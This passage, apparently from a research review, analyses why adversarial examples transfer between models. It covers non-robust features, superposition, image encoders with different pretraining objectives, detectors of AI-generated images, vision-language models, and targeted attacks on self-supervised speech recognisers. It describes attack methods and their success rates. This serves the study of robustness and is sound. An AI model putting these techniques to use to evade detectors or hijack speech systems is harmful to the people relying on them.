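with $\rho$ and $\gamma$ above zero. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. Suppose that photographs of frogs carried a faint checkerboard texture 0.01 brighter than average, and photographs of deer the same texture 0.01 darker. A classifier could separate the two perfectly by that texture. An attacker with a limit of 8/255, about 0.03, could swap one for the other, and a person would see no difference. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, so it has no reason to prefer the shape of the legs.

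Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns of this kind. The researchers chose a new class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier put it in that class, and relabelled it to match. For example, an image of a frog altered to be classified as "deer" was labelled "deer", although a person would still see a frog. They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

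When the researchers chose the new classes at random, the fresh network scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harsher version, they assigned every image of one class to the same new class, for example all frogs to "deer". Visible shapes then mislead the network, because if it relies on them it will call every real frog a deer. The fresh network still scored 43.7%, which it can only have learned to do from the perturbations. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% in the harsher version. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%, so the effect replicated, although its size in the harsher version varies.

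If adversarial perturbations carry patterns that predict the label, transfer needs little further explanation. Two networks trained on samples of the same data are likely to learn many of the same patterns, so an attack that reverses a shared pattern in one network should also reverse it in the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the harsher relabelled set, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from this set were also the most vulnerable, when trained normally, to attacks transferred from the ResNet-50. This result supports the explanation, but five architectures are few, and those that learn well from a ResNet's perturbations may resemble a ResNet in other ways that help transfer.

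### Attacks that do not transfer

Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 that adversarial examples can also be plain bugs, faults of one particular set of weights that say nothing about the data. His evidence was a recipe for making them. The attacker looks for an image $x'$ within the usual limit that makes the following sum small:

$$L\left(f(x'), t\right) + L\left(\bar f(x'), y\right)$$

The first term pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the wrong class $t$. The second keeps $\bar f$, the average prediction of several copies trained from other seeds, at the true class $y$. The resulting image fools $f$ but not the copies. Networks trained on such images, relabeled as $t$, learn nothing useful. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, they scored 11.3% with random classes and 7.8% in the harsher version, both close to chance.

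Ilyas and colleagues accept the result. They claim only that non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples, and they regard Nakkiran's finding as support for their view of transfer, since the perturbations that fail to transfer also contain no usable pattern. This seems right, but Nakkiran's method shows only that such perturbations exist, not how often an ordinary attack finds one.

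Crawford and colleagues score each attack by how far it moves copies of the network trained from other seeds. On an ordinarily trained ResNet50, 64.3% of successful attacks at a limit of 1/255 scored below 0.10, meaning they hardly moved the copies. That share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Tiny perturbations mostly exploit faults of the individual network, but when the limit is large enough to alter a pattern the networks share, PGD does that instead. This switch requires larger perturbations on an adversarially trained network, where the share was still 36.6% at 8/255 and dropped to 3.5% only at 32/255.

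Transfer should therefore improve with $\epsilon$, because larger perturbations overcome larger margins and also make more use of patterns that other models share. At the usual limit of 8/255, attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks rely almost entirely on patterns, while attacks on adversarially trained networks, the kind Chen and colleagues compared, rely on them only partly.

Using this score to explain transfer is somewhat circular, because the score itself measures transfer between seeds. Two other experiments help. The retraining experiment tests whether the perturbations contain anything learnable. Crawford and colleagues also applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to finished adversarial examples. Ordinary ones kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Those made with Nakkiran's recipe kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to their original label. The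 ordinary examples therefore plausibly contain patterns the network learned to recognise, while the others seem to depend on accidental details of its weights.

A successful transfer may not mean that two models respond to a pattern in the same way. An untargeted attack counts as successful if the target model gives any wrong answer. Gu and colleagues give a stricter definition for targeted attacks, under which both models have to output the class that the attacker chose. Waseda and colleagues (2023) examined cases that meet only the looser definition, in which one altered image leads two models to different wrong classes. The feature account can explain these cases. If a texture is common in photographs of both deer and horses, one network may associate it more with "deer" and another with "horse", and adding it to an image of a frog will then produce two different mistakes from one shared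 pattern. But two different mistakes could also mean that the frog image was close to several decision boundaries and any disturbance would have changed its classification. An untargeted transfer rate, such as Chen and colleagues', does not distinguish between these possibilities.

### The same function from different internal features

The word "feature" has so far meant a pattern in the image. Researchers also use it for the numbers inside a network, and models with very different internal numbers can still share every adversarial example. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a short proof. Let the first network compute $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal feature vector and $w$ a final layer of weights. Build a second network by passing the features through the inverse of some matrix $Q$ and adjusting the final weights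 to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w, \qquad \tilde f(x) = w\cdot Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$$

The two networks give equal outputs for every input, including altered images, so any change to the pixels harms both equally. If an attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the features, the first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. These changes are equal only if $Q$ preserves the component of $\delta$ along $w$.

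If $Q$ is a random rotation of a space with $H$ dimensions, the strongest internal attack on the first network changes the second network's output by a fraction of the original amount. This fraction has mean zero and variance $1/H$, and half the time it is negative, meaning the attack pushes the output the other way. With 512 dimensions, the size of a ResNet-18's final features, the typical size of the effect is about 3.5% of the original.

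Gupta and colleagues looked for the same contrast in ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, which differed only in their seeds. They took 20 images of one class and optimised a single perturbation to make the networks assign them all to another chosen class, using one, three, five or seven of the networks at a time. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the networks left out. Perturbations added to an internal layer fooled the networks they were made for but hardly ever the others, except for partial success at the first layer, where the networks' features may not have diverged as much. The test was small and allowed large perturbations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit, 0.25, is about eight times the usual 8/255, so the pixel results are only weak evidence about transfer at the usual size.

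The backbone attack of Arakelyan and colleagues differs from an internal attack in this sense because it alters pixels and uses the features only to choose the direction of the change. It is therefore one of the attacks that can transfer.

The proof shows that finding no matching units in two pretrained backbones does not imply that attacks will fail to transfer between them, because their features may differ only by a rotation. It does not explain why two real networks, which training makes agree on photographs, should also compute similar functions on adversarially altered images.

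### Features packed into too few dimensions

One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly changes the network's reading of others. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features as arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. If an attacker raises feature B by 0.2, the network's reading of feature A falls by 0.1, even though A has not changed in the image. An attacker can change many features at once so that these small errors add up and change the network's answer. Another network with the same arrangement makes the same errors, so the attack can work there too. An attack on A through B fails on a network that stores the two at right angles, because changing B there does not affect the reading of A.

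Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them. When they made the features rarer, the network packed in more of them and became easier to attack, except for one dip in vulnerability where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing. They could not vary superposition directly in ResNet18 on ImageNet, so they measured it indirectly, by how well a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. Reconstruction was better for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests less superposition. PGD examples also activated 2.8 times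 as many of the autoencoder's features in the last stage as clean images did. Gorton and Lewis ran no transfer experiment.

The transfer experiment came a year later. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, after squeezing all the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. In such a network one can calculate the best $\ell_2$ attack from class $j$ to class $k$ in advance:

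$$\delta \propto W_e^\top\left(w_k - w_j\right)$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that does the squeezing and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with an average cosine between 0.92 and 0.97. The formula depends only on the angles between directions, so rotating all the internal features leaves the attack as it was, in agreement with Gupta and colleagues.

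They then trained networks from different seeds with seven classes in two dimensions, and varied how the inputs were correlated. With independent inputs, each seed arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs came in correlated pairs, the arrangements were partly alike and 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all seven classes in a ring, the seeds converged on nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Each figure covers 45 pairs of seeds. The task and the architecture were the same throughout, so the differences in transfer came from the statistics of the data alone. In a control with as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

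The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final classifier and tested whether the angles between class directions predicted how an attack changed the scores of uninvolved classes. With a two-dimensional layer the correlation was 0.89, but that network's clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions for the ten classes, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. With strong weight decay and no narrow layer, the correlation was 0.79. The angles between classes were also similar across seeds, as they must be for the theory to explain transfer. But these tests examined the structure of attacks on one network at a time, and the paper reports transfer rates only for the synthetic task. It presents superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples.

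### When only the pretext task changes

Suppose two classifiers share their architecture, images, labels and fine-tuning recipe, but one was pretrained on Rotation and the other on Jigsaw. The gradient account does not predict whether their gradients will align, but this is easy to check by computing the cosine between them and comparing it with the cosine for two Rotation models with different seeds, on the same test images. If the Rotation–Jigsaw pair is less aligned, attacks should transfer less well between those models at a given $\epsilon$, provided the margins, gradient sizes and smoothness are similar across the pairs. The comparison requires no attacks, so it takes much less compute than a full transfer test.

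If attacks fail to transfer mostly because of bugs specific to individual networks, changing the pretext task should reduce transfer about as much as changing the random seed. Among adversarially trained networks, attacks did transfer about as well between pairs with different pretext tasks as between pairs with different seeds. But this result fits equally well with the idea that the networks in both kinds of pair learned the same non-robust patterns from the same ten labels.

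Superposition makes transfer depend on which features occur together and how tightly the network has to pack them. Both pretext tasks use the same photographs, which favours similar arrangements, but their augmentations may differ. Random colour changes, for example, break the natural link between an object and its colour. After full fine-tuning, the class directions in the last layer should be similar anyway, because they come from the labels. For frozen backbones, the result of Gupta and colleagues implies that if an invertible matrix turns the Rotation features into the Jigsaw features, linear probes fitted to each set with the same labels and no regularisation compute the same function. Even if the raw features look very different, every attack on the pixels then transfers between the two probes.

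The feature account distinguishes most clearly between frozen and fine-tuned backbones, because a feature is useful only relative to a label. In rotation pretraining, the label is an angle. A faint texture that separates frogs from deer does not help separate 90 degrees from 180, so rotation pretraining does not directly train a network to represent it. Jigsaw pretraining may do so if the texture helps match neighbouring tiles. Full fine-tuning then trains both networks on the same ten classes, for which the texture is useful. Training on the same images does not guarantee that both networks will learn it, as Crawford and colleagues point out, because what counts as a feature also depends on how a network processes its input. Still, the account implies that attacks should transfer better between fully fine-tuned classifiers than between linear probes on the same two backbones. The exception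 would be if the fragile patterns that predict object classes are also useful for most pretext tasks, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) calls into question.

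## Transfer between image models with different pretraining objectives

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tests whether the fragile patterns that predict object classes are also useful for most pretext tasks. If they were, a network pretrained on those patterns alone should still learn to tell objects apart. The paper also tests whether attacks transfer between models pretrained in different ways. Both results were mostly negative. Later studies of larger encoders have found results ranging from almost no transfer to fooling rates of about two thirds. Much of this variation comes from differences in the attacks, model architectures and training data.

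### Training on non-robust features alone

The researchers built two altered copies of CIFAR-10, following a method of Ilyas and colleagues. To make one training image, they took a photograph $x$, say of a frog, and another photograph picked at random, say of a ship. They then altered the ship photograph step by step to make this distance small:

$$\lVert h(x) - h(x_r)\rVert_2$$

Here $x_r$ is the altered ship image, and $h$ gives the features that a trained classifier computes just before its final layer. The image got the label "frog".

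For the non-robust copy, they used an ordinary classifier and limited the $\ell_2$ length of the change to 0.5, or roughly two levels per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale. The picture still shows a ship, and only a faint pattern matches the label. For the robust copy, they used an adversarially trained classifier and set no limit, so the ship could turn into something that looks like a frog.

They trained four kinds of model on each copy: SimCLR, MAE, a diffusion model and a supervised classifier. They froze the self-supervised encoders, fitted linear probes on the same altered images and labels, and measured accuracy on ordinary test photographs. These methods reach different accuracies even on normal data, so the paper divides by that baseline. For a type of feature $g$, a data set $D$ and a training method $T$, the relative usefulness is

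$$RU(g, D, T) = \frac{U(g, D, T)}{U(D, T)}$$

where $U(g, D, T)$ is the accuracy after training on images that contain only $g$, and $U(D, T)$ is the accuracy after training on the original images. The overall score for $g$ is its lowest relative usefulness among the four methods.

On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. Ilyas and colleagues, who considered only supervised learning, reported 0.854 and 0.823, so the two kinds of feature looked about equally useful before other training methods were included. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features preserved 64.5% of the supervised network's usual accuracy but only 14.1% of the diffusion model's.

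A score of 0.307 is lower than it sounds. With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so a method that normally reaches 80% would score 0.125 even if it learned nothing. For that method, a score of 0.307 means about 25% accuracy.

The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and not "real" features, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The low score is good evidence that self-supervised encoders do not pass on these features, which is what matters for transfer. It is weaker evidence that the features are useless to them. A supervised network is trained on a picture of a ship labelled "frog", and only the faint frog pattern in the picture can explain the label. SimCLR, MAE and the diffusion model are trained on the same picture without the label, and their training does little to make them represent the faint pattern when a ship fills the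 image. It also damages faint patterns through blurring, hidden patches or added noise. The encoder may therefore have discarded the pattern before the linear probe brings in the labels. The robust copy avoids this problem because its visible content can match its labels.

A reverse test avoids part of this problem. The researchers used a self-supervised model's own pretraining loss to alter random noise until the model treated it much like a chosen photograph. For MAE, for example, they looked for a faint pattern from which the network would reconstruct the photograph. They then trained all four kinds of model on the resulting images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

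| Patterns taken from | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive model | 18.71 | 60.02 | 10.09 | 13.66 |
| Masked model | 12.02 | 21.65 | 22.19 | 15.47 |
| Diffusion model | 14.07 | 14.11 | 18.07 | 31.08 |

The top row is the most convincing. With patterns from the contrastive model, a new contrastive model reached 60.02% and a supervised network reached only 18.71%, although the supervised network had the labels throughout training and could use any pattern that predicted them. The evidence from the masked model is much weaker. Even another masked model reached only 22.19% with its patterns, and a contrastive model did almost as well.

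Starting from photographs instead of noise halved the gap between contrastive and supervised learning on the contrastive patterns, with accuracies of 41.80% and 22.18% respectively. Contrastive accuracy on the masked model's patterns fell to 9.29%, which is chance level.

### Attacks between training methods

The same paper also measures transfer by making adversarial examples against each classifier and testing them on all the others. The contrastive, masked and diffusion classifiers were linear probes on frozen encoders. The comparison also included three supervised networks with different architectures, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3. Every attack used the ordinary classification loss.

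Attacks transferred well among the three supervised networks, despite their different architectures, but poorly between models trained with different methods. They transferred poorly even between the supervised ResNet-50 and the contrastive model, which the main text also describes as a ResNet-50. The paper concludes that the training method affects transfer much more than the architecture does.

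The appendix, however, lists the contrastive model as a ResNet-18. If that is right, the two models differ in depth as well as in training. This is probably a minor problem, because attacks transferred well between a ResNet-50 and an Inception-V3, which differ more than a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18 do.

Labels are a more serious complication. Every layer of the three supervised networks was trained on the same labels, whereas the contrastive encoder was trained without labels and only its linear probe used them. The poor transfer between the supervised and contrastive models could be due to this difference, so transfer might not be poor between models trained on two different pretext tasks.

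The experiment does not isolate the effect of the pretext task, because each of its self-supervised models has a different architecture. The contrastive encoder is a ResNet, MAE uses a small vision transformer, and the diffusion model uses a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it. Adversarial examples transferred well among three supervised convolutional networks, but architecture could still affect transfer between a ResNet and a transformer.

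The masked and diffusion models also encode images with some randomness, which can weaken an attack by itself. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) added random noise to attacked images just before a CLIP-based model processed them. The noise raised the average cosine similarity between the features of the attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71, and the model recovered much of its accuracy. An attack on a diffusion encoder might fail because of this kind of randomness, even if the encoder relies on the pattern the attacker changed.

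These results are compatible with the substantial transfer that Chen and colleagues measured between fully fine-tuned classifiers. The feature account predicts less transfer between frozen backbones like these, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm the prediction.

### How the attacker's loss changes the result

Poor transfer can also come from attacking the wrong loss. A separate experiment compared two attacks on the same network, one that increased the contrastive loss and one that increased the classification loss. Raising either loss had only a limited effect on the other.

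They then removed parts of the contrastive attack, including SimCLR's random augmentation and its projector, a small network that follows the encoder during pretraining. The simplest version of the attack ignores other images and just moves the features $f(x')$ of the altered image away from the original features $f(x)$:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{x'} \lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert^2$$

The last column below gives the accuracy lost as a share of clean accuracy, which corresponds to a net transfer rate.

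| What the attack increases | Accuracy left (%) | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 78.51 | none |
| Contrastive loss with projector and augmentation | 70.31 | 10% |
| Contrastive loss with projector only | 70.21 | 11% |
| Contrastive loss with augmentation only | 71.09 | 9% |
| Contrastive loss with neither | 59.76 | 24% |
| Distance between clean and altered features | 33.20 | 58% |
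| Classification loss | 0.78 | 99% |

The classifier appears to be the same in every row. If so, the difference in loss alone explains why some attacks seem to fail on nine images in ten while others succeed on nearly all of them. A likely reason is that an attacker can raise the contrastive loss by disturbing features that the classifier barely uses. Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test used only 256 images. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but the large differences are too big to be explained by the small sample.

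This weakens the claim that attacks on contrastive and supervised objectives do not transfer. It also affects the reverse test, which used pretraining losses to create its patterns, but it does not explain the poor transfer between training methods in the main comparison, where every attack used the classification loss.

Moving features away from their clean values is sometimes a much stronger attack than you would expect from the 58% above. Pulfer and colleagues reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on the smallest DINOv2 encoder from 96.3% to 7.9% by attacking only its class token, the vector that a vision transformer uses to summarise an image. Attacking the vectors for individual patches instead reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

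The method does worse when the task depends on features that the attack does not disturb. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked detectors that use a frozen backbone to distinguish AI-generated images from real photographs. Attacking the raw features of a CLIP backbone fooled the detector on 50% of the images it had classified correctly. The researchers then trained a small substitute classifier to separate real from generated images, so that the attack could target the features that mattered for this task. Attacking the substitute's features fooled the same CLIP-based detector every time, as did a white-box attack.

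### Transfer between large encoders

Pulfer and colleagues tested attacks between all 18 encoders, which came from seven pretraining methods. They kept the encoders frozen and trained two heads on each, one to classify images and one to mark out objects. Their score is 0 when an attack does no harm and 100 when it does as much harm as a white-box attack on the task, so it excludes mistakes on clean images.

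Transfer between encoders was reportedly rare and followed no clear pattern. It was strongest between DINO and MSN, a method in which a student network sees a partly hidden image and learns to match a teacher's output for another view. Transfer was also more likely between models of different sizes pretrained with the same method, but it was still inconsistent. If the pretraining objective determined whether adversarial examples transfer, results within each method would probably be more consistent.

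Two features of the test probably lowered transfer. First, the perturbations were small. The researchers set the image quality after attack at 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2.5 levels per colour value. A perturbation that used the full nominal limit of 8/255 at every pixel would be about three times as large. Crawford and colleagues found that, on ordinarily trained networks, attacks of the smaller size often exploit faults specific to one network. Second, the classification images came from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, for which models probably have large margins.

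A stronger attack transfers much better. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* introduces dSVA, which trains a network to generate perturbations limited to 10/255. This generator learns from ImageNet photographs to push an encoder's internal features away from their clean values, concentrating on the areas of the image that the encoder attends to most. The researchers trained one generator against DINO, another against MAE and a third against both, then tested the perturbations on 12 other image models.

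The average fooling rate over the 12 targets was 65.1% for the DINO generator and 66.4% for the MAE generator. The targets included convolutional networks, transformers and a model with neither convolutions nor attention, so attacks on self-supervised encoders can transfer well to quite different classifiers. The rates vary widely by target, though. For DINO, they range from 21.27% on MaxViT to 88.51% on EfficientNet-B0.

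The same results show that transfer depends heavily on the attack algorithm. Two earlier generator attacks, CDA and BIA, both used a label-trained ViT-B/16 as their source, but CDA fooled the 12 targets 75.6% of the time on average and BIA only 26.1%. This gap is larger than most that papers attribute to pretraining. dSVA transferred worse to every target from the label-trained ViT-B/16 than from DINO or MAE. If attacks always transferred best between models trained the same way, the label-trained source should have had the advantage.

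The generators trained against DINO and MAE did better on different target models. The MAE generator fooled ResNet-50 on 78.07% of images, compared with 57.59% for the DINO generator. On MLP-Mixer, the target without convolutions or attention, the DINO generator did better, with 78.81% to the MAE generator's 56.64%. A generator trained against both encoders averaged 79.5% and beat each single-source generator on all 12 targets. The paper attributes this to DINO capturing overall shape and MAE capturing local texture. That is plausible, but attacks on two source models usually transfer better than attacks on one, and the paper had no control with two DINO encoders. It also does not report attacks from DINO to MAE or the reverse.

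Adversarially trained targets were much harder to fool. Against eight modern ones, the average fooling rate was 19.1% for the DINO generator and 13.8% for the MAE generator, even though the researchers raised the perturbation limit to 16/255. DINO was the better source for all eight, whereas MAE had been slightly better on average against ordinary models, so the ranking of two pretraining objectives can depend on the target.

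### When DINOv2 is the target

Attacks transfer more unevenly between the detectors that Musso and colleagues built on CLIP, Swin and DINOv2. Swin is a vision transformer that compares patches within small windows, and the version in this study was trained on labelled images. The researchers used their substitute-classifier attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They counted only images that the target had classified correctly before the attack, so their figures are net transfer rates.

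Attacks transferred between Swin and CLIP about 56% of the time. Attacks crafted on either of these models fooled DINOv2 only 8% to 10% of the time. Attacks crafted on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector on 31% of images and the Swin detector on 28%.

DINOv2 was also the hardest to attack directly. White-box PGD fooled its detector on 62% of images and the CLIP and Swin detectors on 100%. This greater resistance explains only a small part of the difference in transfer. Attacks from CLIP and Swin succeeded on DINOv2 at 13% to 16% of the white-box rate, compared with about 56% for attacks between CLIP and Swin.

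The 62% figure may be too low because Musso and colleagues used 14 PGD steps. Pulfer and colleagues used 50 steps and smaller perturbations, and reduced the accuracy of linear classifiers on two DINOv2 encoders from 96% or 97% to zero. The tasks were different, but DINOv2 features are evidently not hard to attack in general. If the attack on the DINOv2 detector was poorly tuned, a better one might also have transferred better to CLIP and Swin. However, poor tuning on DINOv2 cannot explain why attacks made on CLIP and Swin failed against the DINOv2 detector.

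Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 resists transferred attacks because its self-supervised training produces smoother features and its extra "register" tokens remove artefacts from its attention maps. They attribute the transfer between Swin and CLIP to similar pretraining objectives. Swin and CLIP both learn from information that people supply (class labels and captions, respectively), while DINOv2 learns from images alone. But the three encoders also differ in architecture and data, and no experiment in the paper separates these causes.

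### Encoder families and adversarial training

Malik and colleagues examined models that answer questions about images or describe them. Each model in this test paired one of four image encoders with the same language model. The first two encoders were CLIP and FARE, a version of CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning that keeps its features close to the original ones. The other two, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, are larger and were adversarially trained on images and captions from the web, then on ImageNet.

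The paper concludes that transfer follows the encoder's family and that sharing a language model does not help much. Its measure for captions is CIDEr, which compares a generated caption with captions that people wrote. The clean scores of the four models were between 108 and 127. Subtracting each model's score under attack from its clean score gives the points lost at a limit of 8/255:

| Attack made on | CLIP as target | FARE as target | AdvXL-H as target | AdvXL-G as target |
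|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 124.5 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| FARE | 81.6 | 98.8 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| AdvXL-H | 14.7 | 21.3 | 64.3 | 15.3 |
| AdvXL-G | 12.7 | 17.8 | 15.3 | 63.8 |

Sharing a language model clearly does not make attacks transfer, since an attack on the CLIP model destroyed its captions but left the two AdvXL models almost unharmed. The evidence for the claim about families is weaker. FARE attacks kept 66% of their white-box effect on CLIP, but CLIP attacks kept only 4% on FARE, although the two encoders belong to the same family. Attacks from AdvXL-H lowered FARE's score by more points than AdvXL-G's, but the drops were similar as a share of the white-box effect, at 22% and 24%.

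Adversarial training explains the asymmetry between CLIP and FARE better than family membership. In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, attacks built on an ordinary network also failed against an adversarially trained one. An attack on FARE has to change patterns strong enough to survive adversarial training, and CLIP probably relies on those patterns too. An attack on CLIP can use much more fragile patterns that FARE was trained not to rely on.

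All four encoders began with some form of image–caption matching, so these results cannot show how changing the objective affects transfer. They do show that a shared objective is not enough for good transfer, because CLIP attacks barely affected AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G despite the similar pretraining.

### Which comparisons isolate the objective

Most of these experiments change several things at once:

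| Comparison | Architecture | Pretraining data | Other important differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised and contrastive ResNets | Same, or different depths | Same | Only the supervised backbone learned from labels |
| Contrastive, masked and diffusion encoders | Different | Same | Two encoders process images with randomness |
| DINO, iBOT, MAE and MSN as ViT-B/16 | Same | Same | Augmentations and training schedules |
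| DINO and MAE as sources for dSVA | Same | Same | The 12 targets have other designs |
| CLIP, Swin and DINOv2 detectors | Different | Different | Type of supervision |
| CLIP, FARE and the AdvXL encoders | Partly different | Partly different | Only CLIP lacks adversarial training |

The four ViT-B/16 encoders in the study by Pulfer and colleagues offer the best-controlled comparison of self-supervised objectives. Attacks rarely transferred between encoders trained with different methods, though DINO and MSN were among the models with the most transfer. This is moderate evidence that standard attacks transfer poorly between frozen encoders with different objectives.

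The low transfer of small PGD perturbations is not good evidence that the encoders lack common weaknesses. The success of dSVA shows that both DINO and MAE contain patterns that many other networks use, and that an attacker can exploit these patterns by targeting the right internal features. A small PGD perturbation may miss them. Generating adversarial examples with dSVA on one ViT-B/16 encoder and testing them on linear probes for the other three would show whether the low transfer comes from the encoders or from the attack.

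None of these comparisons includes a baseline for transfer between encoders that differ only in random seed, and Chen and colleagues' table lacked one too. Transfer was inconsistent even between encoders pretrained with the same method, so attacks between two DINO encoders might fail nearly as often as attacks from DINO to MAE. However, the encoders within each method also differed in size.

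## Transfer between self-supervised speech recognisers

Most of the image experiments counted any wrong answer as a successful attack. Speech recognition allows a stricter test, because an attacker can try to make two models transcribe a recording as the same chosen sentence. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) tried this on speech models pretrained on different tasks. The attacks often succeeded, whereas attacks between image encoders with different objectives mostly transferred weakly. Later studies support part of their result.

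### Three ways to predict hidden speech

Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Data2Vec have much the same design. A convolutional front end turns the raw sound wave into a sequence of vectors, and a transformer relates the vectors to one another. During pretraining, all three learn to predict something about hidden parts of a recording.

Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Data2Vec all learn by predicting hidden parts of a recording, but they have different prediction targets. Wav2Vec2 uses a contrastive task. It represents short stretches of sound by codes from a learned inventory, and the network has to pick the code for a hidden stretch, such as the "sh" in "ship", from a set that also contains wrong codes. HuBERT uses classification. An algorithm first sorts short slices of audio into clusters, and the network predicts the cluster number of each hidden slice. Data2Vec uses a teacher network, which processes the complete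 recording, and a student network, which receives the partly hidden version. The student predicts the teacher's internal features, averaged over the teacher's top layers.

*InsideSSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) describes these three tasks and a fourth, which is used to train WavLM. In that task, the network receives a recording with added noise or overlapping speech and predicts HuBERT-style cluster numbers for the original clean speech.

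Engineers turn any of these networks into a recogniser by fine-tuning it on transcribed recordings, usually with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The network outputs a letter or a blank for each short slice of audio, and a fixed rule merges the repeats into words.

### Why a chosen sentence is a stricter test

The usual score for a transcript is its word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. An untargeted attack only has to raise the WER, so the output can be gibberish, whereas a targeted attack has to make the recogniser output a sentence the attacker chose.

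Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, even with full access to the model. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tried both on Whisper, a recogniser trained on labelled speech. On the multilingual "small" version, untargeted attacks raised the word error rate from 2.0% to 75.4%. Targeted attacks produced the exact target sentence on only nine of 17 recordings, although they used slightly louder noise.

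A targeted attack that transfers is also much stronger evidence that two models share features. An image classifier with ten classes has only nine wrong answers, so two models can easily make the same mistake by chance. But a recogniser with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{20}$ possible five-word outputs. If the same noise makes two models output "turn the lights off now", they almost certainly responded to it similarly.

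Earlier targeted attacks rarely transferred between speech recognisers. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah et al. (2022) identified six properties that affect this transfer: input type, use of MFCCs (a compact description of sound), use of recurrent networks, output type, vocabulary size, and output sequence size. Any comparison between self-supervised and other recognisers has to account for these properties, because Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Data2Vec are similar in several of them.

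### One sentence, several models

Olivier and colleagues took 85 recordings and searched for noise to add to each one so that both a Wav2Vec2 model and a HuBERT model would transcribe it as a chosen sentence. They set the signal-to-noise ratio at 30 decibels (dB), so the speech had 1,000 times the power of the noise. An attack can become too specific to its source models, so they tested the noise on a third model, Data2Vec-Base, to decide when to stop searching. They then tested the altered recordings on other models.

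Their word-level success rate is 100% minus the WER measured against the attacker's sentence, with negative values counted as zero. It is therefore close to the share of the attacker's words that appeared in the transcript, rather than the share of recordings whose transcript matched the attacker's whole sentence.

| Target model | Connection to the models used in the attack | Word-level targeted success |
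|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-XLarge | Same pretext task as one source | 80.9% |
| Data2Vec-Large | Same pretext task as the model that decided when to stop | 66% |
| WavLM | Pretext task extends that of one source | 21.7% |
| Models without self-supervised pretraining | None | 5.9–7.5% |

These are high rates for a targeted attack on speech, but the top two do not measure transfer to an entirely new pretext task. HuBERT was one of the source models. Data2Vec supplied no gradients, but the researchers decided when to stop the search by testing the attack on a smaller Data2Vec model, which probably raised the success rate on the larger one.

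The WavLM result is hard to reconcile with any simple link between related pretext tasks and transfer. WavLM's task is the closest to HuBERT's, yet it was the hardest of the three self-supervised models to fool. This may be because it was trained on distorted audio. *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking* (2023) explains that this training is meant to make its features less sensitive to noise.

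The same altered recordings also disrupted the models without self-supervised pretraining. When any transcription error counted as a success, the success rate was 100% on the self-supervised models and 63% to 91% on the others, a fairly modest difference. The noise therefore caused errors in ordinary recognisers but did not make them produce the chosen sentence. Even their targeted success rates of 5.9% to 7.5% may be partly due to chance, since common words such as "the" sometimes fall in the right place.

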